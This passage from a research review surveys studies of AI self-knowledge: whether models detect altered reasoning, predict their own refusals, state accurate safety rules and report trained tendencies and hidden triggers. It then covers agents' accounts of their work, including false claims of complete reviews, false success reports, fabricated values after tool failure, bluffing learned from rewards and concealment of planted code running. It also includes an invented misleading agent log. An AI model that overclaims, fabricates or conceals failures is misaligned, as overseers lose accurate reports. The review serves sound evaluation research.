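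A model may not need special knowledge of its own writing to detect that its output has been altered. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the written reasoning of four open models. The models detected changes only slightly better than chance when warned, and no better than chance without a warning. They did about as well on another model's reasoning as on their own. When told that a step had been changed and asked which one, they found a paraphrased or deleted step less than 10% of the time. They found an irrelevant inserted step, which would stand out to any reader, 42.5% to 89.5% of the time.

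Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, offer a possible reason why higher surprisal so rarely leads to a report. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and forced its answer to begin with "Haggis is". The model then reported that someone had supplied the opening. The researchers replaced the model's stored activations for the user's question with those from a request to describe haggis. Even when they did this after the answer was complete, the model usually reported that the opening was its own.

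The model therefore seems to compare its answer with what the question led it to plan, but only when it has to give a verdict. Changing just the part of the activations that tracks surprise and uncertainty did not change the verdict, while changing the rest reproduced the full effect. At least in this model, surprise at a text and the report that someone else wrote it depend on different mechanisms.

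## Stated limits compared with actual behaviour

A limit is part of how a model normally works, so the model has no disturbance or damage to detect. Experimenters can check a stated limit only by asking the model to do something the limit rules out.

### Predicting refusals

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested whether four models could predict their own refusals of 300 requests. The requests covered ten sensitive topics, such as weapons and fraud, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Gondil added two paraphrases of each, for about 900 trials per model. On each trial the model read the request, predicted whether it would refuse, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh conversation, without its prediction. Partial refusals, such as declining the request but offering something safer, counted as refusals.

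A hit here is a correctly predicted refusal, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that did not happen. Accuracy depends both on how well a model can tell the two kinds of request apart and on how readily it predicts refusal. Signal detection theory separates the two with these formulas:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- Bias: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z(p) gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a proportion p of the area lies. For example, z(0.5) = 0, z(0.95) = 1.645 and z(0.05) = −1.645. The theory assumes that each request gives the model some evidence that it will refuse, and that the model predicts refusal when this evidence passes a cut-off. d′ measures how far apart the evidence is for the two kinds of request, and a value of 0 means the model can't distinguish them. A negative c means the model leans towards predicting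 refusal.

Two invented models show the difference:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy if it refuses half the requests | Accuracy if it refuses a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 99% | 20% | 3.17 | −0.74 | 89.5% | 81.9% |

The two are almost equally sensitive. The second makes more mistakes because it predicts refusal too readily, which causes the most errors when refusals are rare.

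Gondil's results show a similar pattern:

| Model | d′ | c | Accuracy | Accuracy at highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 76.3% |

Llama and Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same d′, but Llama's accuracy is nearly 16 points lower because it predicted refusal far too often. Llama's d′ and c imply a false-alarm rate of about 22%, which doesn't quite match its 31% error rate on requests that it rarely or never refused, where nearly all errors must be false alarms. Either rate is many times that of Sonnet 4.5, which is under 3%.

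Accuracy was lower, at 55.6% to 78.8%, on requests near the boundary, which a model refused in some wordings but not in others. This is only weak evidence of poor self-knowledge, because the behaviour itself was inconsistent. A model that refuses one of three wordings but makes the same prediction for all three can be right at most two times out of three. The Claude models were right at least 75% of the time, so they must have had some success in predicting which wording would change the outcome. Three trials can only give a refusal rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so Gondil's finding that almost no request had a rate between 40% and 60% is weak support for Gondil's conclusion that models are rarely undecided.

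Confidence ratings were useful for only some of the models. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest rating to 85% of its predictions, and nearly all of those were right. GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating to 87% of its predictions, but these included 80% of its errors, so the rating did little to separate right predictions from wrong. Llama was less accurate at its highest confidence than overall.

The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed. GPT and Claude models often decline one part of a request and help with another, which a yes-or-no prediction can't express.

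### Auditing stated safety rules

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked models for general rules instead of predictions about single requests. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, each answered five questions about 45 categories of harm. Four questions covered the model's default response, when it refuses, when it complies, and whether the framing of a request matters. The other asked for a one-sentence statement of its policy. The prompt warned the model that its answers would be tested.

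DeepSeek-V3.1 then acted as a judge and sorted the stated rules into four types:

- **Absolute:** the model refuses every request in the category.
- **Conditional:** it refuses unless a stated condition holds, such as an educational purpose.
- **Adaptive:** both conditions and framing, such as a fictional setting, affect its response.
- **Opaque:** the statement is too vague to test.

Mittal compared the rules with the models' behaviour on three sets of prompts. The most important was SORRY-Bench, which has 450 harmful prompts and 9,000 rewordings of them, such as versions in slang, misspelled text and other languages. A model's score in a category is the share of prompts on which it did what its rule predicts. Its overall score is the average across categories, leaving out opaque rules.

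| Model | Categories with an absolute rule | Overall score | Refusals, original prompts | Refusals, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 44% | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |

In most violations, a model claimed to refuse all requests in a category and then complied with one. DeepSeek, for example, stated that it always refuses requests for religious proselytizing, but wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. Such a post is not dangerous, so the stated rule was wrong rather than the behaviour. A model asked for its "safety policy" on a subject may assume that the subject is dangerous.

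For 13 of the 45 categories (29%), o4-mini gave no testable rule. When asked about hate speech, it replied only "I'm sorry, but I can't share that." This may be suppression rather than ignorance, since a model trained to refuse questions about hate speech may also refuse questions about its own hate speech policy.

The scores are a poor measure of how well models know their limits. Under Mittal's method, all three testable types of rule predict refusal on every SORRY-Bench prompt, so a model's score on these prompts is the share it refused. All 14,072 violations came from these prompts. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score whatever rules it had stated, so o4-mini's 0.800 may only show that it refuses more often than the others.

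Nearly all of the violations came from reworded prompts. Llama complied with 44% of the 450 original prompts, so these account for at most 198 of its 6,783 violations. The original prompts account for no more than 8% of any model's violations. The violations still count against a model that claimed to refuse regardless of framing, since slang or a few misspellings were often enough to change its response. But they mostly show that refusals are fragile, and the models' stated rules were considerably more accurate for plainly worded requests than the overall scores suggest.

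GPT-4.1's lead over DeepSeek and Llama may also come from the scoring. Mittal appears to have tested adaptive rules only on the ten original prompts in each category, while one absolute rule was tested on 207 prompts. GPT-4.1 stated adaptive rules for 32 categories. Its score of 0.636 on those rules would mean about 116 violations in 320 original prompts, close to the figure of about 113 in Mittal's breakdown. GPT-4.1 therefore faced far fewer reworded prompts than the models that claimed absolute refusal.

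Mittal describes the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, as external to the four models, although it is one of them. This probably made little difference to how the rules were classified. When GPT-4o repeated the sorting, its labels matched DeepSeek's for 156 of the 180 rules, including 43 of the 45 from DeepSeek itself. Most of the differences were in o4-mini's rules, 13 of which DeepSeek classed as absolute and GPT-4o classed as opaque. That could raise o4-mini's share of untestable rules from 29% to as much as 58%.

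DeepSeek also decided whether ambiguous replies were refusals, and GPT-4o did not recheck those decisions. A program classified the clearer replies by searching for 48 refusal phrases. A similar program in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) agreed with human labels only 80% of the time. The phrases that Mittal quotes are all English, so a long refusal in Chinese might count as compliance. Mittal also counted a prompt as refused if Microsoft's Azure service blocked it before it reached the model, which happened with at least one of o4-mini's recorded refusals.

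### Describing learned tendencies

Developers rarely publish enough about a model's training to show which limits it should have learned. Researchers can get a clearer test by training a tendency into a model themselves. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to pick the riskier of two options, using examples that never labelled an option as risky. Lindsey reports that one such model answered "Risk-seeking" when asked to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries. The model had not been trained to describe itself.

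In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three main experiments on open models. One model learned to take risks, another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it had to get someone to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it first. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The answers matched the trained behaviour 100% of the time for risk, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for the two secret words.

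A very small adapter was enough. A layer of the model normally turns an input x into Wx, where W is its weight matrix. The researchers' adapter changed this to

Wx + s (a · x) b

where s is a fixed scale and training sets the lists of numbers a and b. Whatever the input is, the change always lies along the direction b, and only its size varies. The adapter therefore does something close to concept injection, which also adds a fixed pattern to the activations.

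In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that larger adapters can learn the same solution. They trained one on risky or safe choices and measured what it added to Gemma 3 12B's activations. The addition had nearly the same or nearly the opposite direction for a training example and a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Training a single fixed pattern directly also changed how the model described itself. They suggest that the model already represents the concept of risk and uses it in many tasks. Training pushes the activations towards that concept, which changes both the model's choices and its self-description.

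Lindsey takes the success of a single pattern as a sign that awareness of tendencies partly relies on an introspective mechanism like the one that detects injected concepts. But steering alone may explain this. A pattern that makes "risk" a more likely answer in general will also make it a more likely answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" If so, the model should also describe other agents as risk-seeking. The sample questions that Bozoukov and colleagues list are only about the model itself, so they can't rule this out. The researchers did find that the effect was specific to its subject. The pattern for risk made a model describe its code as insecure at most 22% of the time, so training had not produced a general readiness to admit faults.

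An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey also describes, is harder to explain as steering towards one concept. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to give randomly chosen weights to the features of options when choosing between them. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have worked them out from general knowledge about AI and must have learned them from the fine-tuning.

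Models can also fail to report tendencies that appear only under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model learned this almost perfectly and applied it to new examples, but it was worse than the untrained model at reporting that it had a trigger. Betley and colleagues had better results with the same kind of task, so the failure is not universal. The failure matters for oversight because ordinary testing easily misses hidden triggers.

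*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tests whether models' self-descriptions change along with their behaviour, both when a tendency appears and when it goes away. Fine-tuning on wrong answers or insecure code can make a model harmful in many unrelated ways, which is called emergent misalignment. The researchers produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1, using 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then fine-tuned the models again on correct answers or secure code.

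At each stage they measured how harmful the model was on 320 provocative prompts, counting only the worst of ten replies to each. They also asked the model to rate itself on scales such as good to evil and honest to dishonest. Across the 15 models, including the originals, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

The trivia models illustrate both the success and its limits (scores run from 0 to 1):

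| Stage | Measured harm, average of three sizes | Measured harm, full-size model | Self-rated harm, average of three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on right answers | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Retraining largely repaired the full-size model, but the averages imply that the two smaller models still had a measured harm of about 0.56, down from about 0.67. Their self-ratings after retraining can't have averaged more than about 0.21, so an engineer who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the smaller models had been repaired too.

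The trivia results also have a simpler possible explanation. A model trained to give wrong answers might answer "Are you helpful or unhelpful?" wrongly too. If it would originally have called itself helpful, it would now call itself unhelpful without having assessed its behaviour. The full-size trivia model shifted most on the helpful/unhelpful pair. The models trained on insecure code, which had not been trained to answer questions wrongly, also rated themselves as more harmful, but the shift was smaller. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that a harmful self-description may partly be a learned behaviour, and they advise against relying on self-reports alone.

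### Asking about AI in general

Even an accurate self-description may not be specific to the model that gives it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine evaluations on twelve models, counting three twice because each was run with and without reasoning. The evaluations covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, discrimination and breaking an airline's policy.

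Each evaluation measures how often a model does something under different conditions. One measures how often a model gives in when a user disputes its correct answer, with each of 57 academic subjects as a condition. The researchers asked each model to predict its rates and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. If a model gives in more often on law than on physics and its predictions follow such differences, the correlation will be positive even if every prediction is too low. The score is zero if the model predicts the same rate for every condition.

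They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general":

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI in general | +0.16 |
| The model's own measured rates under other conditions | +0.19 |
| The exact test items, asked about itself | +0.24 |
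| The exact test items, asked about AI in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items, average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself did not. With the exact items, the difference between the two questions was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any advantage from asking about the model itself is small. A model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) nearly as well as its own (+0.27).

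A lack of differences between models only partly explains the low correlations. In the test of knowledge, models largely had difficulty with the same subjects, so self-knowledge could add little. In the airline test, nearly all of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, but its self-predictions with the exact items still reached a correlation of only +0.11.

Asking models about themselves rather than about AI in general did consistently raise or lower their estimates. For harmful behaviour, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI in general when given only a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact items. When a high rate would reflect well on them, as with correct answers, they rated themselves higher than AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, though they had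 predicted beforehand that models would understate their rates.

In a follow-up with six smaller models, 72% of the models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% for an otherwise identical question about AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models answer "Would you do this?" with a policy, such as "I would not", and answer the question about AI in general with an estimated frequency. The absolute rules in Mittal's audit may arise in a similar way. Naming the bad behaviour more explicitly made the denials stronger. When the prompt explained that a test was about picking wrong answers for points, Gemini's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to zero.

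With the exact items, asking about AI in general reduced the average understatement from 9 points to 2. It did not make individual predictions more accurate, since the typical error stayed about the same size (24 points compared with 23).

### Why the results differ

The experiments on learned tendencies compare versions of a model that differ in one large respect, while Blandfort and Pawar compare many conditions within a single version. These comparisons test different abilities. If fine-tuning makes a model give in to users 90% of the time instead of 40%, the model might correctly report that it gives in easily but be unable to report whether it does so more often on law or on physics.

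The mechanism that Wang and colleagues propose would explain why large trained changes are easier to report. If a tendency works like a fixed pattern in the activations, that pattern is also present while the model answers a question about itself. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that an ordinary tendency exists only in how the weights respond to many different situations, and that no single computation contains its overall rate. A model asked for that rate therefore could not read it from its activations and would answer from what it has learned about AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar present this as a hypothesis and did not examine activations.

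Their fine-tuning experiments fit the hypothesis. They trained four models to predict features of their own answers to single prompts, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reported rates barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19.

Training on the rates themselves worked better, but only for the kind of rate in the training data. It also changed the behaviour the model was learning to predict. On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), the measured tendency shifted by an average of 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B and 0.27 in Llama. After training, Llama's predictions partly described its behaviour before training. Researchers who check such a model against its old behaviour will overestimate its self-knowledge, so they need to measure the behaviour again after training.

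For single prompts, the evidence of special access is mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped predict that behaviour better than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage might come from reasoning that only the model itself had seen, but Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing first, also had the advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage on a related task. After Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on records of their own behaviour and of each other's, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

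### Refusal prediction under the same control

Gondil did not ask the models about AI in general or have them predict one another's refusals, but the published figures allow a rough comparison with a rule based only on a request's level of harm. Sonnet 4 seems to have refused 0.3% of requests at the third of Gondil's five levels of harm and 57% at the fourth. If it refused almost nothing below the third level and almost everything at the fifth, a rule that predicts refusal only for the top two levels would make about 65 errors in 900 trials. Sonnet 4 made 63 errors when predicting its own refusals.

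Sonnet 4's 93% accuracy is therefore no evidence that its predictions use information specific to itself. It could be estimating how harmful a request is and predicting that an AI assistant would refuse the harmful ones. Gondil doesn't give enough detail to repeat the calculation for Sonnet 4.5, whose accuracy was higher. Models would probably predict refusals about as accurately if they were asked about AI in general, since the request itself contains most of the information.

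That control would need careful interpretation, because a model might use its own reaction to a request to predict what another model will do. Blandfort and Pawar saw signs of this when they showed models exact test items and asked about another model by name. The answers fitted the answering model's own behaviour (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). A good score on the general question could therefore still involve some access to the model's own processing.

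A better test would use requests that some models refuse and others answer. There should be many of these, since Gondil's figures imply that GPT-5.2 refused about 40% of requests and Sonnet 4 about a quarter. If each model predicted its own response to such requests better than the other model's, general knowledge of AI assistants could not explain the result. A prediction based on such general knowledge may be good enough for an overseer who only wants to know whether a particular request will be refused, but it would not reveal that a particular model has lost a limit that most assistants have.

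### Older and newer models

Most of the tested models have successors. Sonnet 5 has followed Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and GPT-5.5 and the GPT-6 models have followed GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V3.1 and the Llama 3 models also have newer versions. The largest models Blandfort and Pawar tested (Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) are more recent, although GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest.

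The older refusal results may not apply to newer models, because refusals have changed. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's unexplained refusals were identical, whereas newer models varied their wording and gave reasons. Phrase lists like Mittal's may miss more of the newer refusals.

Gondil found that Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own refusals better than Sonnet 4 did, which suggests some progress. Blandfort and Pawar found no clear advantage for larger models in predicting their own rates. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the difference in correlation was +0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so larger models could still be modestly better.

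*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) compared 18 models on questions about their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. The paper measured skill as improvement over a simple rule. For example, a model whose answers change only 5% of the time can score 95% by always predicting no change, but it has zero skill by this measure. On the prompt-edit questions, several smaller models showed more skill than stronger ones.

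Even strong models made simple mistakes in predicting their own behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a misleading sentence in the prompt would not change their answer to a school maths problem. They solved the problem correctly without the sentence, but adding it changed their answer from 623 to 622 in at least nine of ten trials. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would use a function from a list of standard ones, but it did so in only one of five attempts.

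## Agents' reports of what they have done

Reporting a past action should be easier than predicting a refusal or detecting damage. The agent's commands and their output are usually still in its context when it writes its final report, so it only has to describe them accurately. The Replit agent did this when it admitted deleting the database. But agents often overclaim, reporting more work or success than the record supports.

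Suppose a user asks an agent to review the four files of a payment program, fix a rounding bug and run all the tests. The agent's (invented) log contains five steps:

1. List the folder: refund.py, invoice.py, tax.py, ledger.py
2. Open refund.py: full text returned
3. Search all files for "round(": one match, at line 88 of invoice.py
4. Edit line 88 of invoice.py: saved
5. Run the tests: 112 of 140 passed, then the time limit was reached

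Its final report reads: "I reviewed all four files and fixed the rounding bug in invoice.py. The tests pass."

| Final report | Log | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "I reviewed all four files" | All of refund.py, one line of invoice.py, nothing from the other two | False claim of completeness |
| "fixed the rounding bug" | A saved edit | The edit is real, but the log doesn't establish that it works |
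| "The tests pass" | 112 of 140 passed before time ran out | False |

If the agent had described only the bug and the edit, it would have said nothing false about the review, but the user would probably still assume it had read all four files. "I read refund.py and only searched the others" would be an honest account of the same work. The second row needs a different kind of check, because someone has to run the program to see whether the bug is gone. Researchers therefore check claims about results against the final state of the files or database, not just the log.

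### Claims of a complete review

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five review tasks. The agents had to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, check a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security problems, review a cloud configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. The researchers did not break any tools or hide any files, and each task's files fitted into every model's context window. In the prompts, they asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

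To measure coverage, the researchers identified the lines in each file that appeared in no other file of the task, then used a program to search the recorded tool output for those lines. A file counted as touched if at least one of them appeared, whether the main agent or a subagent (a second agent that does part of the work) had read it. The test is lenient because an agent can touch a 1,000-line file by reading one line. Even so, agents left at least one required file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

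Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each agent's report with the list of touched and untouched files. In 52.8% of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In 27.5% it did not mention that the review was incomplete, and in 19.6% it admitted this. Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and silence as misleading, which makes the rate of misleading reports 80.4% overall and between 59% and 96% for individual models.

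False claims and silence are worth separating because models differ greatly in which they produce:

| Model (incomplete runs only) | Falsely claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Grok-4.6 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |

About three-quarters of Grok-4.6's incomplete reviews gave the user no warning, yet a checker that looked only for false statements would rate it by far the most honest of the three. These omissions matter because the users had asked which files the agent read. The same silence can be harmless if the user doesn't care.

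Each task also contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more (76.8%), but their users at least knew the review was incomplete.

Delegation makes accurate reporting harder, because the main agent may have to rely on a subagent's account of what the subagent read. In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Agents required to use subagents were more likely to touch every file. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models.

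These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce overclaiming.

### False success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims with the results of their work. Part of the evidence comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps such as email, payments and shopping. Automatic tests check whether the agent made the right changes to the apps' databases. If the task is to pay a friend, for example, the agent fails unless the payment is in the database. The agent also records "success" or "fail" when it finishes. Advani calls a run a false success if the agent recorded "success" but failed the tests.

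Agents recorded success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). The runs came from four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani excluded two of the four available agent designs because they record success whenever they finish, and also excluded runs in which the agent recorded nothing.

Smyth and colleagues count a false success as an overclaim only if the agent's own log contradicts it. An agent that pays the wrong friend and records success may have made a mistake. Many of the AppWorld cases were probably more blatant, because the best predictors of false success were series of read-only calls after which the agent declared the task done without having changed anything.

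Advani also tested whether other AI models could detect false success. Three judge models received the list of calls from each of 200 failed AppWorld runs, half of them false successes and half honest failures. The best judge's AUROC was 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. However, the judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and it hadn't in any of the 200 runs. A judge that correctly rated every run a failure, with equal confidence, would also score 0.5, so this result is weak evidence that the judges can't detect failure.

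A fairer test used τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which a program compares the final records with the correct ones. The best of five judge models distinguished false successes from real ones with an AUROC of only 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the transcripts contained usable evidence. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

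### When someone else can check

In the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, only the agent can change the records. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check whether the phone works and tell the agent if it still doesn't. False successes made up 3% of failures in telecom, compared with 44% to 52% in the other two areas (Advani's detailed breakdown gives 45% for airline and 48% for retail).

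Advani presents this as an observation, not proof that independent checking reduces false success. Only one area is of this kind, with 15 false successes, and it differs from the others in more than the customer's role. The counting method may also have contributed. Advani identified claims of success by searching closing messages for wording such as "successfully" or a refund amount, which may suit airline and retail tasks better than phone repairs.

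Telecom agents can declare success too early when nobody contradicts them. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a run without a simulated customer in which a GPT model declared its task done at a connection speed of 27.5 Mbps, although the task required at least 200 Mbps.

### Progress reports during a task

Wang and colleagues mainly studied reports that agents give while still working. They instructed agents in the telecom tasks to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: needs information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. The researchers determined the correct tag for each message by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reading the environment's state.

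GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose a correct tag more than 90% of the time before acting and 87% to 89% of the time after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. Five models did worst in the middle of the task. Of their wrong tags at that point, 82% to 90% were for a stage they had already passed, and the rest indicated completion too early.

Some newer models make the opposite error and report finished work as unfinished. After the researchers removed formatting that their program could not read, GPT-6 Astra's reports were right every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time after it had completed the task. All of its errors after completion described the work as unfinished. Such models nearly always said the work was unfinished until the customer gave some sign that the problem was solved, so they may have taken "completed" to mean that the customer was satisfied.

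In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues used scripted two-step tasks in which the agent had finished only the first step, such as moving a meeting but not yet telling the participants. The researchers then removed the tool for the second step and added a note that another system would handle it. Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses, although the agents' actual progress was the same. This was only partly because the models reported their progress more often. The share of reports that claimed completion also rose, from about 20% to 85%.

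The models may have interpreted "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do, in which case many of these reports would be misunderstandings. A follow-up experiment varied the missing tool and the reassigned responsibility separately, and each increased false reports of completion. This result doesn't rule out misunderstanding, because a model without the necessary tool might also conclude that its part is over.

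When the researchers repeated the question to models that had wrongly reported completion, all 820 answers were wrong again. When they deleted the earlier wrong report from the context, at most 0.6% of any model's answers were correct, so consistency with the earlier report was not the only cause of the errors.

### Lost or unclear records

Experiments can distinguish false reports caused by a lost or unclear record from those with other causes, but they have not yet shown how to tell a habit learned in training from deliberate deception.

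An agent can lose the record of its actions when a long session approaches the limit of the context window. Many agents then undergo compaction, in which a model replaces the history with a short summary. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of compaction on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. Twelve models compressed the history of a partly finished run to about a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from the summary. Its success rate fell to 56.7% on average.

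Some summaries presented tentative findings as settled or lost track of progress. Both errors were more common when the agent stopped too early than when it used up its remaining steps. *Slipstream* (2026) adds that an agent's later behaviour can't reveal such an error, because every later step is based on the faulty summary. The agent may therefore describe its context accurately and still give a false report.

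Compaction is too rare to be the main cause, at least in coding, where *TraceLab* (2026) found it in 9.7% of real sessions. It also probably doesn't explain Smyth and colleagues' results, because they chose files that fitted into the context window.

Even a complete log may not show clearly that something failed. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values from fictional company systems and made every tool call return something unusable. None of the model's answers were dishonest under the main prompt when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success and returned a redacted value. In the dishonest answers, the model presented an invented or unusable value as the answer, or blamed a restriction that did not exist.

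Requiring the model to first state whether the retrieval had worked cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% across all types of failure. This suggests that the model often didn't recognise the failure until the prompt made it check. If it had been trying to hide failures, it would presumably also have hidden the ones that the tool reported openly.

However, a clear error message does not always lead an agent to report a failure. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents file-reading tools that returned errors and asked questions about the files. The share of responses that did not report the failure ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. In related tasks, some agents wrote a fake file and presented it as the one they could not download. These tasks often allowed a plausible guess, such as a multiple-choice answer, while the model in the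 other study had to supply an exact value from a private system, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

### Training that rewards looking finished

If a grader can't tell whether an agent did the work, a report that claims success may get a higher score than one that admits a gap, and training will then make false claims more likely. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model.

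Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this mechanism on small models. In one task the model had to decide whether a program was correct. The answer "buggy" earned a reward r only if the model also supplied an input that made the program fail. The answer "correct" always earned a reward b, even when the program was buggy. Suppose the model finds a working input with probability p when it tries. On a buggy program, the two answers then earn on average:

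- Honest attempt: p × r
- Bluff: b

As a first approximation, training should preserve honesty if the expected reward for an honest attempt, p × r, is greater than the guaranteed reward for bluffing, b. If p = 0.7 and r = 1, training favours bluffing when b = 0.8 and honest attempts when b = 0.5.

In seven set-ups, no model trained with a reward above this threshold ended up mostly bluffing. In six of them, at least one reward below the threshold reduced honest answers to 3% or less. Some models trained with rewards just below the threshold recovered, because training also made their honest attempts more successful.

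In one set-up with logic puzzles, the models kept the relevant information after honesty collapsed but no longer reported it. A classifier trained on their activations before the rewards took effect still separated the two kinds of puzzle with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, although most of its scores had shifted towards the false answer.

The researchers varied the reward itself, so their results are causal evidence that this kind of reward can teach a model to bluff. But the models were small, and they were judging programs and puzzles, not describing their own actions. The experiments therefore don't establish that similar rewards caused commercial agents to overclaim, and outsiders can't inspect how those agents were trained.

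### Mistaking a plan for an action

An agent's context often contains both its plan and its log, and the agent might mistake a planned step for a completed one. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest rate of false success on τ²-bench, often reasoned about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

None of these studies changed the plan while keeping the actions the same, which would directly test whether models mistake planned steps for completed ones. The progress reports are some evidence that models don't generally make this mistake. A model that did should overstate its progress, but most of the wrong reports in the middle of a task understated it.

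### Deliberate deception

An agent deceives deliberately only if it has the correct information and gives a false report in order to mislead. In some experiments the agents clearly had the information. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes agents that ran planted code hidden in a file with the same name as an ordinary software module. In 46 of the 62 trials in which the code ran (74%), the agent expressed awareness of a risk at some point. Only 13 final reports (21%) mentioned the security problem, and some of those falsely denied that the code had run.

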